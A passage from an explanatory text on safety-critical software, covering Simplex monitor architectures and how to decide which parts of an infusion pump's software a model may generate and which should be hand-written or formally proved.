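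But the monitor exists because the complex controller may be wrong, so it must allow for the worst command that controller could give. If the motor can speed the arm up as quickly as the brake slows it down, the arm could reach 1.5 metres per second by the end of the 50 ms. It would travel 6.25 cm in that time and another 11.25 cm while braking, so the monitor has to take over when the worker is still 17.5 cm away.

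Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous checks on the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between controllers. They also have to show that the complex controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. Sha used the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control rules that Boeing developed for the older 747.

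Simplex is the best argument for letting a model write a large and complicated controller, but it has limits. The monitor can only respond to what its sensors measure, so it won't protect a worker they don't detect. Simplex also needs a safe action that is always available, and a plane in flight can't just stop. It doesn't require the trusted parts to be written by hand, but it keeps them small, which makes careful writing and proof more practical.

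### Sorting the parts of an infusion pump

For a drug that supports blood pressure, a nurse might enter a dose of 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. For a 70 kg patient and a solution with 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the pump must deliver

5 × 70 × 60 / 1,600 = 13.1 millilitres an hour.

The parts of the pump's software differ in how much harm they could do and how well engineers can check them:

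| Part | Harm if it is wrong | Can engineers specify it completely? | Strongest practical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and event log | Usually minor, but a misleading screen can cause a wrong dose | Partly | Tests and trials with nurses |
| Dose calculation | Severe | Yes | Proof, or a test of every permitted input |
| Motor control and pulse count | Severe | Mostly, apart from some hardware behaviour | Timing analysis and tests on the real pump |
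| Air-bubble detection | Severe | No, because sensor signals vary | Tests with recorded signals and real bubbles |
| Overdose monitor and cut-off | Severe | Mostly | Proof, and tests with deliberate faults |

A model could reasonably write most of the menu code in a medical device, because there is a lot of it and most faults would be visible. Developers should be stricter about the screen that shows the dose, because a nurse may act on a wrong number.

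The dose calculation can do far more harm, but that alone isn't a reason to write it by hand. The 2,500 possible weights, 500 doses and 200 concentrations make 250 million combinations, which a computer can test in about four minutes at a million a second. The results can be checked against a separate calculation, written by someone else from the pharmacists' formula. If a model left out the factor of 60, almost every test would fail.

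The case for writing code by hand is strongest for the motor control. Tests and reviewers can both miss a timing fault like the one in the pulse count, and the engineer who designs the interrupts has to work through the details needed to write the code anyway. A company with a good tool for analysing interrupts might still let a model write it.

There is a case for both hand-written and generated code in air-bubble detection. One engineer might write it by hand because nobody can specify every sensor signal, so the team will need to understand the code when a hospital reports a missed bubble. Another might have a model generate several versions and compare them on thousands of recorded signals, including some not used during development. She could argue that these tests are better evidence than reading the code. Her argument depends largely on how well the recordings represent real patients,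 tubes and drugs.

Whether to write the overdose monitor by hand is also a close decision. Suppose the monitor has its own sensor and acts once the patient has received half a millilitre too much. If a fault ran the motor at 1,000 millilitres an hour, the monitor would react in about two seconds. It must use separate code to calculate the permitted amount from the prescription, because if it took the rate from the main program, it would not detect an error in that rate.

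Stopping the pump isn't always safe either, because a patient's blood pressure could collapse without this drug. For such a patient, it may be better to sound an alarm and let a simple controller keep the pump running at the prescribed rate. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide this before anyone writes the monitor.

If a model wrote the motor control, one engineer might write the monitor by hand so that the two come from different sources. The monitor may be only 150 lines, so writing it by hand is little work compared with developing the whole pump. A second engineer might let a model write those lines in SPARK and use the time she saves to write the specification herself. She would then have the tools prove that the monitor responds to every excess reading. Both engineers would still have to test the monitor on a real pump, because neither careful writing nor a proof can show that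 the sensor measures the flow correctly or that the relay opens.
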